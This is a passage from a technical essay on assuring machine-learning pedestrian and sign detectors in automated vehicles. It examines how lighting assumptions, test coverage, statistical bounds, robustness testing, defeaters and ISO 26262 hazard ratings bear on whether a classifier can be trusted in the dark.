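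Elsewhere, the use case gives little detail about light. The robustness requirement covers three levels of ambient light, "normal", "bright" and "dark", but doesn't give a value in lux for any of them. Together with the levels of rain, fog, glare, obscuration and damage, they give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and a data requirement calls for images of every viable one. But the table that maps the data to these conditions has columns only for rain, fog and glare, so it doesn't show how many dark images the data set contains.

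The camera raises a similar problem, because the team collected its roughly 52,000 images on German roads with a different camera from the one in the target vehicle. Hawkins accepts this because the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. Cameras with the same resolution can differ greatly in image noise in dim light, so the log should record whether "comparable" includes performance in low light.

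Units are also a problem for fog. The selected model keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5, on a scale of how strongly software has altered the test images. Hawkins notes that test results may lead the team to renegotiate the requirements, for example by allowing the vehicle to drive only up to a certain level of fog. The team would have to convert 0.5 into something like a visibility distance in metres before a car could check it as an assumption.

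The use case covers a single pass through development and ends with verification, so it doesn't show what ISO/PAS 8800 requires once the vehicle is on the road.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that exists only in a simulator, along with the software and data. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, an ML component checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the component finds one, the car brakes.

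Borg and colleagues chose the narrowest ODD they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The headlights are off, the sensors are clean, and the conditions are described as "clear daytime weather with overhead sun". That description gives no measured limits, but this causes little difficulty in a simulator, where the developers control the sun's position.

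The data match this description closely. The team simulated 4,928 scenes with eight types of pedestrian, and 100 scenes with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as objects that should not trigger the brakes. Little else in the images varies except the clouds. The team also recorded the distribution of colours across the data set and uses it to check new images. Night-time images would have a very different distribution, so this check enforces the lighting assumption on the training data, but it has no effect once the car is driving.

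While the car is driving, SMIRK relies on an out-of-distribution detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because the network has learned to rebuild only images like those in the training set, it does worse on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original x and the rebuilt image x′:

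e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If e exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and doesn't brake for it. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away.

An independent team tested the pedestrian detector on about 209,000 images that had played no part in development.

| Measure | Limit in the results | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
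| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the autoencoder, the detector produced too many false detections. Adding it solved that problem, and it rejected all the geometric shapes. But it also rejected real people, which increased the number of images with missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The miss rate still met the 7% limit. In their earlier hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues had judged that a driver can brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract sudden braking for no reason.

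The autoencoder offers little protection if the lighting assumption fails. It examines only the area around a pedestrian the detector has already found, so it never runs if darkness hides the pedestrian from the detector. If the detector did find someone at night, the autoencoder might even make matters worse by rejecting the unfamiliar dark image, which would keep the car from braking.

An earlier version of SMIRK came closer to monitoring the lighting. Its autoencoder received the whole camera image and showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a cone or a cube changes so little of a whole image that the autoencoder couldn't distinguish these shapes from pedestrians, so the team switched to a smaller area of the image. Borg and colleagues expect future systems to combine several selections from the image. SMIRK's lighting condition is clearly recorded, but the published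 system has no mechanism designed to detect when that condition isn't met. The erroneous behaviours the team reports, such as missing partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, all occurred in simulated daylight.

### A model entry for the lighting assumption

The entry below contains the information needed to check the assumption and act on it. All its values, including the document numbers, are illustrative.

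| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The vehicle relies on the pedestrian classifier only in daylight within the tested range |
| Measured quantity and limit | Illuminance at the pedestrian, at least 2,000 lux |
| Source | Too few test images below 2,000 lux, and camera noise in dim light |
| Evidence that depends on it | Verification report V-12, which supports claim G1.1 |
| Hazard | H-03, failing to brake for a pedestrian |
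| Monitor | Windscreen light sensor with a threshold of 3,000 lux, cross-checked against the camera's exposure time |
| Response | Takeover request, then a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't responded within 10 seconds |
| Owner | Perception safety engineer at the vehicle maker |
| Occasion for review | New camera, windscreen or model version, or a reported near miss in poor light |

The monitor's threshold is higher than the limit because the sensor can't measure the light at the pedestrian directly. The margin also gives the driver time to respond. The hazard field refers to the vehicle's hazard analysis, which the safety engineers maintain. Naming the evidence that depends on the assumption lets a later engineer see which test results no longer apply if the light falls below the limit or the limit turns out to be wrong.

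Comparing the fields can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in any one of them. On a clear evening, the light takes several minutes to fall from 3,000 to 2,000 lux, so a 10-second takeover fits within the margin. At the entrance to a tunnel, the light can drop below both values almost at once. A car at 100 km/h would then cover nearly 280 metres in poor light before the minimal risk manoeuvre began. A reviewer who compares the limit with the response can spot this and ask for a second trigger, such as a map of tunnels.

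Glare should have its own entry, because a reading of the light level doesn't reveal it.

### What manufacturers must declare to regulators

Regulators approve whole vehicles, so manufacturers declare the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) to them rather than each component's assumptions. Under the deployment rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, a manufacturer must state the ODD in its permit application and certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside that ODD. The manufacturer must also name common conditions, such as fog, snow or wet roads, in which the vehicle can't drive itself reliably, and describe how the vehicle reacts to them.

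EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, leaves the manufacturer to set the limits of the ODD. It also lists conditions that the driving system must be able to recognise, including light intensity, time of day, rain and fog. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires the system to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the range of its sensors. The manufacturer must describe its strategies for doing so, which can include slowing down or returning control to the driver.

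The permit that the California DMV issued in June 2023 for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, is an example of a declared restriction. It allowed the system to operate on certain highways only in daylight and at no more than 40 mph, and excluded heavy rain and heavy fog. Like other limits stated in words, "in daylight" is unclear about dusk and tunnels, at least to the public, who see only the summary.

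A declaration also does not show why a limit exists. In 2021 the same department allowed the robotaxi company Cruise to operate commercially in parts of San Francisco only between 10 pm and 6 am. These hours do not show which of the car's components had been tested in the dark, or whether any of them would have trouble with a low sun. The component-level record has to include this information.

### Whether anyone reads the record

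People stop reading long records. Borg and colleagues had to produce 34 documents and arguments to follow the 2021 version of AMLAS. They conclude that even a system restricted to one pedestrian on an empty road in perfect weather needs a large safety case. A car for city streets would need many more assumptions, and the one about light could easily appear hundreds of pages into the record.

Borg and colleagues' own safety case for SMIRK shows what readers can miss. One requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results apply a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of sequences fail, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues nevertheless report that SMIRK meets all its requirements. If specialists can overlook this in a safety case they wrote for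 others to examine, a busy engineer can certainly overlook one line about lighting.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page offers a prototype tool that builds the safety case automatically as the team adds its documents. Such a tool makes records easier to produce and can show which parts are missing, but it also removes one occasion when someone had to think about each entry.

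Organised reading seems to work better. The SMIRK team formally inspected two documents, the system requirements and the data specification. Each reviewer studied the document alone from an assigned perspective, and two weeks later they all met to go through it together. Inspecting the requirements led the team to add two missing ones, on recognising pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance. This was a single project, and nobody measured how the same reviewers would have done without assigned perspectives. Still, it suggests that the objection applies mainly to records that people receive without being asked to do anything with them.

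The objection is also weaker for assumptions that the car can check. If engineers set the light monitor's threshold directly from the entry, the car applies the limit on every drive, even if nobody opens the log again. Other entries are useful only if someone reads them, such as the assumption that the camera used for the training images behaves like the car's own camera in dim light. A team that wants a short list for its reviewers could start with these entries.

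## Why a violated assumption undermines the assurance of a classifier

Suppose a pedestrian classifier met its safety requirement in every test, all of them in good light, and a car is now using it after dark. The test report is as accurate as it was in the afternoon, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to trust the classifier. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The claim that the classifier meets its requirement rests on tests.
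2. The tests sampled certain conditions, here those with good light.
3. A test supports claims only about the conditions it sampled, unless a further argument extends it to others.
4. The car is now outside the sampled conditions.

No evidence therefore supports the claim that the classifier meets its requirements in the car's current conditions. The claim may still be true, and Hawkins and colleagues write only that the classifier "may not" do so in low light. But a safety case needs positive evidence, so its absence is reason enough for the car not to rely on the classifier.

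The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Engineers can sometimes show that an untested condition makes no difference. If a conventional program calculates braking distance from speed alone, they can read the code and see that darkness doesn't affect the result. But light affects every pixel a classifier receives, and nobody can work out how the classifier will label a darker image by reading its millions of learned parameters.

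Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, asks how much statistical confidence a set of test results gives and whether the assumptions used to extrapolate from them are valid. A bigger sample of the same kind helps only with the first question. Ten thousand more daytime images, for example, would narrow the confidence interval around the classifier's daytime score but provide no evidence about its performance at night. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, separate these problems using a scale that puts confidence intervals on one level and, on a higher level, doubt about whether the evidence is complete enough to support a probability judgement.

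Burton also describes a "specification paradox", which arises because data take the place of a specification. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, both sets have the same gaps. A classifier trained without night images can then achieve excellent results on a test that also lacks them.

### Error rates and the mix of conditions

Let p(c) be the share of driving in condition c, and e(c) the classifier's error rate in that condition. The overall error rate is the sum over all conditions:

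E = Σ p(c) × e(c)

Take a classifier that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% in the dark. (Both rates are invented, and pedestrians are assumed to be equally common in both conditions.) On a test set that is 5% dark, it misses

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

In a fleet that does 40% of its driving in the dark, it misses

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 9.2%

As in the earlier example of a test set with few night scenes, the result changes even though the classifier stays the same. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data in operation and the data used for training and testing. In this case, if the team reported a miss rate for each condition, it can correct for the shift by putting the fleet's own share of each condition into the formula.

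That correction fails if the team tested no dark images. The miss rate in the dark could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the fleet's overall miss rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2%.

Even a correct average miss rate can mislead, because it combines conditions in which the classifier performs differently. On an unlit road at midnight, this classifier misses one pedestrian in five, whatever the fleet's average over the year. A requirement on the miss rate should therefore apply to each condition separately, as a robustness requirement does.

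The team's choice of verification data also affects the average. Paterson and colleagues expect this data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. If half of a verification set showed darkness, the same classifier would miss 11%. Each of these three percentages depends on how common darkness is, so none is the classifier's "real" miss rate. A safety case that quotes only one of them omits how the miss rate varies with darkness.

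The shares can also change after the vehicle enters service, for example if a delivery company extends its hours into the evening. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues note that a safety case for an ML component relies on predictions and assumptions about its environment, which may be wrong from the start or become invalid as the environment changes. They add that developers may then have to retrain the model to keep the assurance case valid. Retraining weakens the existing evidence, because the old test results describe the old model.

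Darkness can also undermine calculations about backup systems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. In one example, two detectors with separate cameras each find 85% of vehicles. If the misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases, and the example claim in the template is 2%. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the true figure depends on conditions such as weather and time of day, and recommend using a worst case if possible.

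A calculation with invented rates shows how much this matters. Suppose each detector misses 5% of vehicles by day and 55% in the dark, and 20% of the driving is in the dark. Each still misses 15% overall. But even if their misses are independent within each condition, both miss the same vehicle in

0.80 × 0.05² + 0.20 × 0.55² = 6.25%

of cases, nearly three times the original estimate. In the dark alone the figure is about 30%. The two cameras are separate pieces of equipment, but they're both in the same darkness.

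### How many dark images are enough

A team might reply to the second premise that its tests did include darkness, as many public data sets do. For example, researchers often train and test detectors on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images. Of its 10,000 validation images, 3,929 show night scenes, according to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026). A team with enough dark images has evidence about darkness, so the argument against relying on its classifier in the dark no longer works. How many images are enough depends on the miss rate the team wants to rule out.

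If a classifier's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses nobody in n independent images, each with one pedestrian, is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So if the true miss rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 images would happen at most about one time in twenty. A team that sees such a run can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 0, the formula gives 1 for every value of p, so a team with no images can't rule out any miss rate.

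The table shows the results of the exact formula for the night images in the BDD100K validation set. They are for the best possible case, a hypothetical detector that finds the one pedestrian in every image.

| Weather at night | Validation images | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3,274 | 0.09% |
| Rainy | 286 | 1.0% |
| Snowy | 273 | 1.1% |
| Foggy | 7 | 35% |

A detector could score perfectly on tests in night-time fog and still miss a third of pedestrians. The statement "the test set includes darkness" is therefore too general to show that the detector is reliable.

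These bounds are also optimistic. A single miss in 300 images raises the 1% bound to about 1.6%. Dependence between images has a larger effect. If the 300 frames come from ten drives, and all frames from a drive succeed or fail together, the team effectively has ten observations, and the bound rises to 26%.

Many driving images contain no pedestrians. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* divides driving scenes into six groups: city, highway and residential streets, each by day and by night. For its test results on people, it required at least 200 images and 500 people per group. City streets qualified by day and by night, but residential streets qualified only by day. Safety engineers worry about pedestrians on dark residential streets, yet one of the larger driving data sets has too few of them for the study's purposes.

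Glare is even harder to find in driving data sets. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists which adverse conditions each data set covers, and counts a low sun and strong backlighting as glare. Two of the listed data sets, MSU-4S and A9, include night scenes but no glare. A team that relies on either could have good evidence that its classifier works in the dark but none that it works when the sun is low.

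### Detectors in low light

Recent experiments show that the loss in low light can be severe, and also that it can be small.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) first tested several types of detector on clear-weather images from BDD100K. The best, a medium-sized model from the widely used YOLO family, scored 0.83 out of 1 for cars. The study then tested the detectors on ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in adverse conditions. For buses, the score was 0.66 in fog, 0.20 in rain and 0.07 at night. Switching data sets changes other things besides the light, such as the camera and the streets. But the fog and night images both come from ACDC, so the switch can't by itself explain the gap between 0.66 and 0.07. Buses were an extreme case, and the study found that the loss depended on an object's size and structure as well as on the illumination.

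Training a detector on daytime images can make it worse at night. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides matched day and night images of the same scenes. A YOLOv11 detector trained only on COCO, a general collection of photographs, scored 0.316 for cars in the night images. After further training on DarkDriving's daytime images, it scored 0.166. These scores compare two versions of the detector on the same night images and don't measure the fall in performance from day to night. A team that adapts a general detector to its own roads using only data collected during the day may therefore lose some of the detector's original night performance.

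The weakness affects more than one design. *AegisBench* (2026) tests search-and-rescue detectors that look for people in aerial images. Performance collapsed in all three of its very different architectures, including a transformer, when the researchers artificially darkened the images. As a check, they ran one detector on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of 759 people. They had no matching daytime images from that collection, so some of the failure may come from unfamiliar scenes rather than darkness. People also look much smaller from a drone than from a car, so the result is only a rough guide to driving.

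Other detectors performed little or no worse at night. *WorkIng* (2026), a data set of motorway work zones, reports an overall score of 43.5 by day and 44.0 at night for PETR, a detector that uses only cameras. CenterPoint, which uses lidar and so supplies its own light, scored 79.4 by day and 81.6 at night. The researchers warn against comparing the day and night scores directly. The night test also left out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians because the data had too few of them, so the results give some evidence about cars and trucks in work zones at night but none about pedestrians. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also found only a slight effect, but it compared detectors on a single night scene, which was full of headlights and street lamps.

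Published results on performance loss in the dark range from no loss to almost total failure, depending on the detector, its training, the object and the kind of darkness, so a team can't use this literature to look up the loss for its own classifier. This supports the third premise. Someone who expected modern detectors to cope with the dark would have been right about work-zone traffic and badly wrong about buses, and would have had to test the detectors to find this out.

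### Extending the evidence with generated images

The third premise allows for a further argument that extends a test to other conditions. One option is to generate the missing images. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. For verification, they suggest altering existing images when real ones cannot be obtained, such as images of a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

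Generated images can be evidence that a classifier works if they are used in testing and are realistic enough, but using them in training only changes the classifier, perhaps for the better. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) examines how to fill gaps in test sets, and deliberately creates one by cutting BDD100K down to 1,000 day images and 100 night images. By the rule of three, testing on 100 images can't show that the miss rate is below about 3%. Adding a few thousand generated night images would tighten that bound only for generated images. The team would still need real night images to show that the generated ones are like them.

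Well-designed experiments include such a comparison. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) adapts day-trained detectors using synthetic night images mixed with varying amounts of real ones, and compares them with a detector adapted using the full set of real night images. *AegisBench* adds two useful checks. It trains detectors on mild and moderate artificial darkness and reserves the most severe level for testing, to see whether any improvement carries over. It also measures performance under 24 other disturbances, since training for darkness could make a detector worse at something else.

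Software can also brighten dark images before they reach the detector. *DarkDriving* tested several ways of doing this, but only one improved detection at night when the detector was trained on general photographs. Adding such a step also changes the component, so the team would have to repeat its tests.

### Extending the evidence by measuring tolerance

A team can also measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, present a tool that does this for haze, blur and changes in contrast. For haze, it replaces each pixel x with

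x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its level, from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (a uniform block of colour). If two pixels differ by a certain amount in the clear image, they differ by 1 − ε times that amount in the hazy one, so ε = 0.5 halves the contrast between a sign and its background.

For each test image, DeepCert searches for the haze level at which the classifier's answer becomes wrong. It starts at 0.5 and repeatedly halves the search interval, moving up after a correct answer and down after a wrong one. It stops when the interval is narrower than a set width, which was 0.002 in the experiments. Combining the results for many images gives a curve of accuracy against haze.

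The researchers tried the tool on six small networks that sort 32-by-32-pixel images of speed-limit signs into seven classes. The most accurate network on clear images got 98.8% right, and a similar one got 98.4%. The second network was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7 and when the contrast changed. A team that chose by the score on clear images would therefore have picked the weaker network for thick haze. Haze also seemed to have almost no effect on how well the networks recognized one class of sign, because both gave that answer for a completely uniform image. A test that used only this sign would have shown near-perfect performance in fog so thick that nothing was visible.

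This kind of testing tries particular haze levels and can miss a failure at some level in between. DeepCert can also use formal verification, which covers every level from 0 to p. It translates the network and the haze formula into constraints, and a solver searches for a level at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If none exists, the classifier provably labels the image correctly throughout the range. For the 30 images the researchers checked on two of their smallest networks, the proofs and the tests gave the same limits.

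More conventional proofs limit how far each pixel may change, whatever the cause, and a network that is more robust by this measure can be less robust to haze. For one of the 30 images, the second network tolerated a larger change per pixel than the first (0.006 compared with 0.002) but less haze (up to 0.53 compared with 0.62).

Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert in their 2025 stop-sign example, where an illustrative curve falls below the required score beyond a fog level of 0.5. They argue that if fog in normal operation stays below that level, the team can claim that the detector meets its robustness requirement for fog. This properly addresses the third premise because it gives an argument for extending the clear-weather tests to fog. It also adds a new key assumption, that fog will stay below 0.5.

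A standard model of fog can roughly convert this level into a visibility in metres. The fraction of an object's light that gets through falls exponentially with distance d, so ε = 1 − e^(−βd), where β measures the density of the fog. Meteorological visibility is the distance at which 5% gets through, or about 3/β. A stop sign 80 metres away reaches ε = 0.5 when β = 0.693/80 ≈ 0.0087 per metre, or a visibility of about 350 metres. In the same fog, ε is about 0.29 for a sign 40 metres away. A limit on ε is therefore hard to interpret without a distance. The model also assumes even fog and a camera without noise, so a team would want to check the result against photographs of real fog.

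The method's proofs also cover only the images in the verification set, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques don't yet scale to networks as large as those in many industrial applications. The haze formula is also a poor model of darkness. If C is black, the formula becomes x′ = (1 − ε)x, which dims the image evenly. Software could undo this almost perfectly by multiplying every pixel by 1/(1 − ε), but it couldn't restore a real night image this well because the camera's signal contains noise. A classifier could therefore pass the simulated test at high ε and still fail after sunset.

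### Where the tested range ends

The fourth premise, that the car is outside the tested conditions, suggests a sharp boundary. Since light fades gradually at dusk, someone might conclude that the argument fails at dusk, or perhaps in every case.

Noon and midnight are still different conditions even though no sharp border separates them. Support for the claim weakens gradually as the light fades. At a light level slightly below the darkest test images, the results are still a fairly good guide, but they become a worse one as it gets darker. A team can handle this by setting its limit well inside the range it has tested, so that the car stops relying on the classifier before it reaches light levels where the support is unclear.

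Data sets show the same vagueness. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) trains one detector on the day images in BDD100K and another on the night images, and combines them. The paper uses images of dawn and dusk, and 1,876 images whose time of day the data set lists as "undefined", only for testing, which is a sensible way to find out what happens between two well-covered conditions.

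Experiments can also treat light as a continuous quantity. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varies the height of the sun from 90 degrees below the horizon to 90 degrees above it, and the density of fog from 0 to 100%. Low light and dense fog, combined with partly hidden objects, made detection significantly worse. If low light and fog worsen each other's effects, the minimum light level that is safe in clear air may be too low in fog.

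Testing a component at several levels of an operating condition doesn't guarantee that it is safe between those levels. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance. In tests at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and rain, the network behaves safely at all but three points, and nobody would have predicted those three from the results at neighbouring points. The guidance recommends collecting more data around such points. For light, it would be reasonable to space the tests most closely where conditions change fastest or where the classifier's score starts to fall, probably at dusk and at tunnel entrances.

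### Violated assumptions as defeaters

In philosophy, a defeater is a reason that cancels the support for a conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues apply the idea to safety cases and distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the conclusion without showing that it is false.

In the philosopher John Pollock's well-known example, a wall looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If a red lamp is shining on the wall, it may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, if a classifier was tested only by day, its test results are no longer a reason to believe that it meets its requirement once night falls. If the team then tests the classifier in the dark and it misses 20% of pedestrians, the team also has a rebutting defeater, because it now has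 evidence that the classifier fails its requirement there. Published results on other detectors make the doubt more serious, but they are not rebutting defeaters because they concern different models.

Burton and Herd describe an approach that separates the argument for safety from the reasons for confidence in it. It involves checking whether the context is valid, the evidence is trustworthy, and the reasoning is appropriate. If a classifier tested in daylight is used in darkness, the test report remains sound, but the change affects the context. Repeating the daytime tests more carefully would improve the evidence without resolving the problem with the context.

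Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to include defeaters in the argument so that reviewers can see them. The developers then respond to each one with new evidence, further claims, or a reason why it doesn't apply. Any remaining doubt lowers confidence in the claim. Researchers are still studying how to calculate this loss, and in many cases people simply judge whether the remaining doubt is significant.

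Their list of defeaters for ML components includes the four below. The lighting examples are invented.

| Defeater | Lighting example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The data don't represent the real world | Nearly all the test images show daylight | Compare the light in the test images with the light on the road, and add images |
| The trials miss critical situations | No test has a pedestrian beside oncoming headlights | Look for difficult cases in past incidents |
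| The data change over time | The fleet starts to work evenings | Reassess the data regularly and keep collecting more |
| The test equipment has a flaw | The light meter read too high | Audit the tests and repeat them |

If the light meter used in testing was faulty, the results are undermined until someone repeats the tests. Nightfall undermines the results of daylight tests only temporarily, because the same report supports the same claim again in the morning without any new work. A reviewer who signs the safety case can't know whether a particular car will be driving in daylight or in the dark. The developers can respond with evidence that the classifier works in the dark or that the car won't depend on it there.

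## From a violated assumption to a hazard on the road

A team with no evidence that its classifier works in the dark still has to assess how much that matters. Missing a parked car across the street for a few frames is usually harmless, but missing a pedestrian in the vehicle's path may be fatal. The 2021 version of AMLAS covers this step in one sentence, Note 37, which states that developers who consider violated assumptions should link them to the system safety analysis to identify the effect on the vehicle's hazards and risks. The note gives no method, so the team has to take one from safety engineering.

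### Why an error rate isn't a risk

Two classifiers with the same error rate can put people in very different amounts of danger. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) separate hazardous errors from benign ones by context. Failing to detect a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while missing one far away may make no difference.

The hazard also depends on the kind of error. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups perception errors by their consequences. If the system misses an object, it treats an unsafe situation as safe, and the car may not brake when it should. If it reports an object that isn't there, the car may brake unnecessarily. Errors in distance and speed can have either effect. For example, reporting a vehicle as farther away than it is can be as bad as missing it.

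Perception errors also do more damage when they last longer. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle with imperfect perception. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the detection frequency reached about 75%, and the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Suppose one detector misses every tenth frame, and another works perfectly for 27 seconds, then detects nothing for three. Both miss 10% of frames, but at 50 km/h a car with the second detector travels about 42 metres without detecting anything.

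*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that most of the accident risk in its model came from failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to a hazard, rather than from perception failures. But the model's parameters made perception failures rare. A team can't assume they are rare once the light has fallen below the tested range, so the finding doesn't justify worrying less about the classifier in those conditions.

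### From the stop sign down to the images

Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They also set illustrative limits for false detections and position errors.

| Requirement on the detector | Limit | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Find any stop sign on the planned path | In 95% of frames within 80 metres | The car enters a junction without stopping |
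| Report no stop sign where none exists | Less than a 1% chance of a false sign per frame | The car stops suddenly and a following car runs into it |
| Put the sign in the right place | Within 1.2 metres of its true position | The car obeys a sign meant for other traffic |

At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car records about 170 frames while it covers the last 80 metres, so the first limit allows eight or nine misses per sign. Misses scattered over the approach would probably do no harm. But if the team pools the frames from all its signs, a detector can pass by finding 19 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth, which could well be the one on an unlit road. Applying the 95% limit to each sign separately would prevent this.

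At 30 frames per second, a false sign in 1% of frames means one about every three seconds. The limit makes sense only if the decision component waits for several detections before it brakes. Paterson and colleagues mention that a detector could mistake a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign. Such an object can produce the same error in many consecutive frames.

The tolerable position error depends on the object. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats an error of about one metre as critical for other road users, because it can assign them to the wrong lane. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, allow 50 centimetres for pedestrians.

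The team then has to translate these requirements into quantities that it can measure on a set of images. Two of them are

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real signs

The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and the team chooses the score above which a detection counts. Lowering this threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes.

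The team also compares the detector's box with the true one to decide whether a detection is correct. The intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and the detector's is 10 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 1,200 pixels and the total area is 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The team sets a minimum IoU for a correct detection.

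Paterson and colleagues set the required mAP at 0.90 and say the team must justify this figure by showing that the three original requirements hold. The justification is needed because a detector can reach 0.90 and still miss too many objects. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never finds the rest at any threshold. Its average precision is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, so it passes, but the vehicle needs it to find 95%.

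Position causes a similar problem, because IoU measures overlap in pixels rather than distance in metres. If the software judges distance by a sign's apparent size, a box that is 10% too small in width and height makes a sign 80 metres away seem about 89 metres away. The IoU is still 0.81 if the boxes have the same centre. The team therefore has to show that any position error above 1.2 metres produces an unacceptable IoU. Paterson and colleagues describe the converse check, that an unacceptable IoU also breaks the distance requirement, which would not catch this error.

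The robustness requirement applies the mAP limit to every viable combination of conditions, and the data must cover them all. The three levels of ambient light and four entries for glare (none, or an angle of 0, 30 or 60) alone give 12 combinations, including darkness with glare straight ahead, as from oncoming headlights. A team that assumes good light removes the dark combinations, along with their images and tests. Anyone tracing the requirements can then see what work the team avoided and which hazard it left unaddressed.

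### Severity, exposure and controllability

To trace a violation up to the vehicle, the team needs a way to compare the hazards it finds. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, has engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* sets out:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that a person may not survive).
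- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It describes how likely the car is to be in the situation, and not how likely the component is to fail.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower total gives "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

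The next table applies these scales to three ways the good-light assumption can fail. The ratings are examples for a hypothetical Level 2 car that drives itself in town at up to 60 km/h while a driver watches the road.

| Step | Dusk | Tunnel | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The light fades below the tested range within minutes | The light drops below the range almost at once | The light level stays high, but the sun shines into the lens |
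| Effect on the classifier | It recognises pedestrians at 30 metres instead of 50 | It misses objects while the camera adjusts, and some afterwards | It misses objects near the sun |
| Behaviour of the car | It brakes too late | It doesn't brake | It doesn't brake |
| Hazard | Failing to stop for a pedestrian | Failing to stop for a broken-down car | Failing to stop for a pedestrian |
| Severity | S3 | S3 | S3 |
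| Exposure | E4, since it happens every evening | E2, since the town has one tunnel | E3, on clear mornings and evenings |
| Controllability | C2, since the driver can still see | C3, since the driver has about a second | C3, since the sun dazzles the driver too |
| Measure | Reduce speed, then stop relying on the classifier | Use a map to act before the entrance | Detect glare in the image, and slow down |

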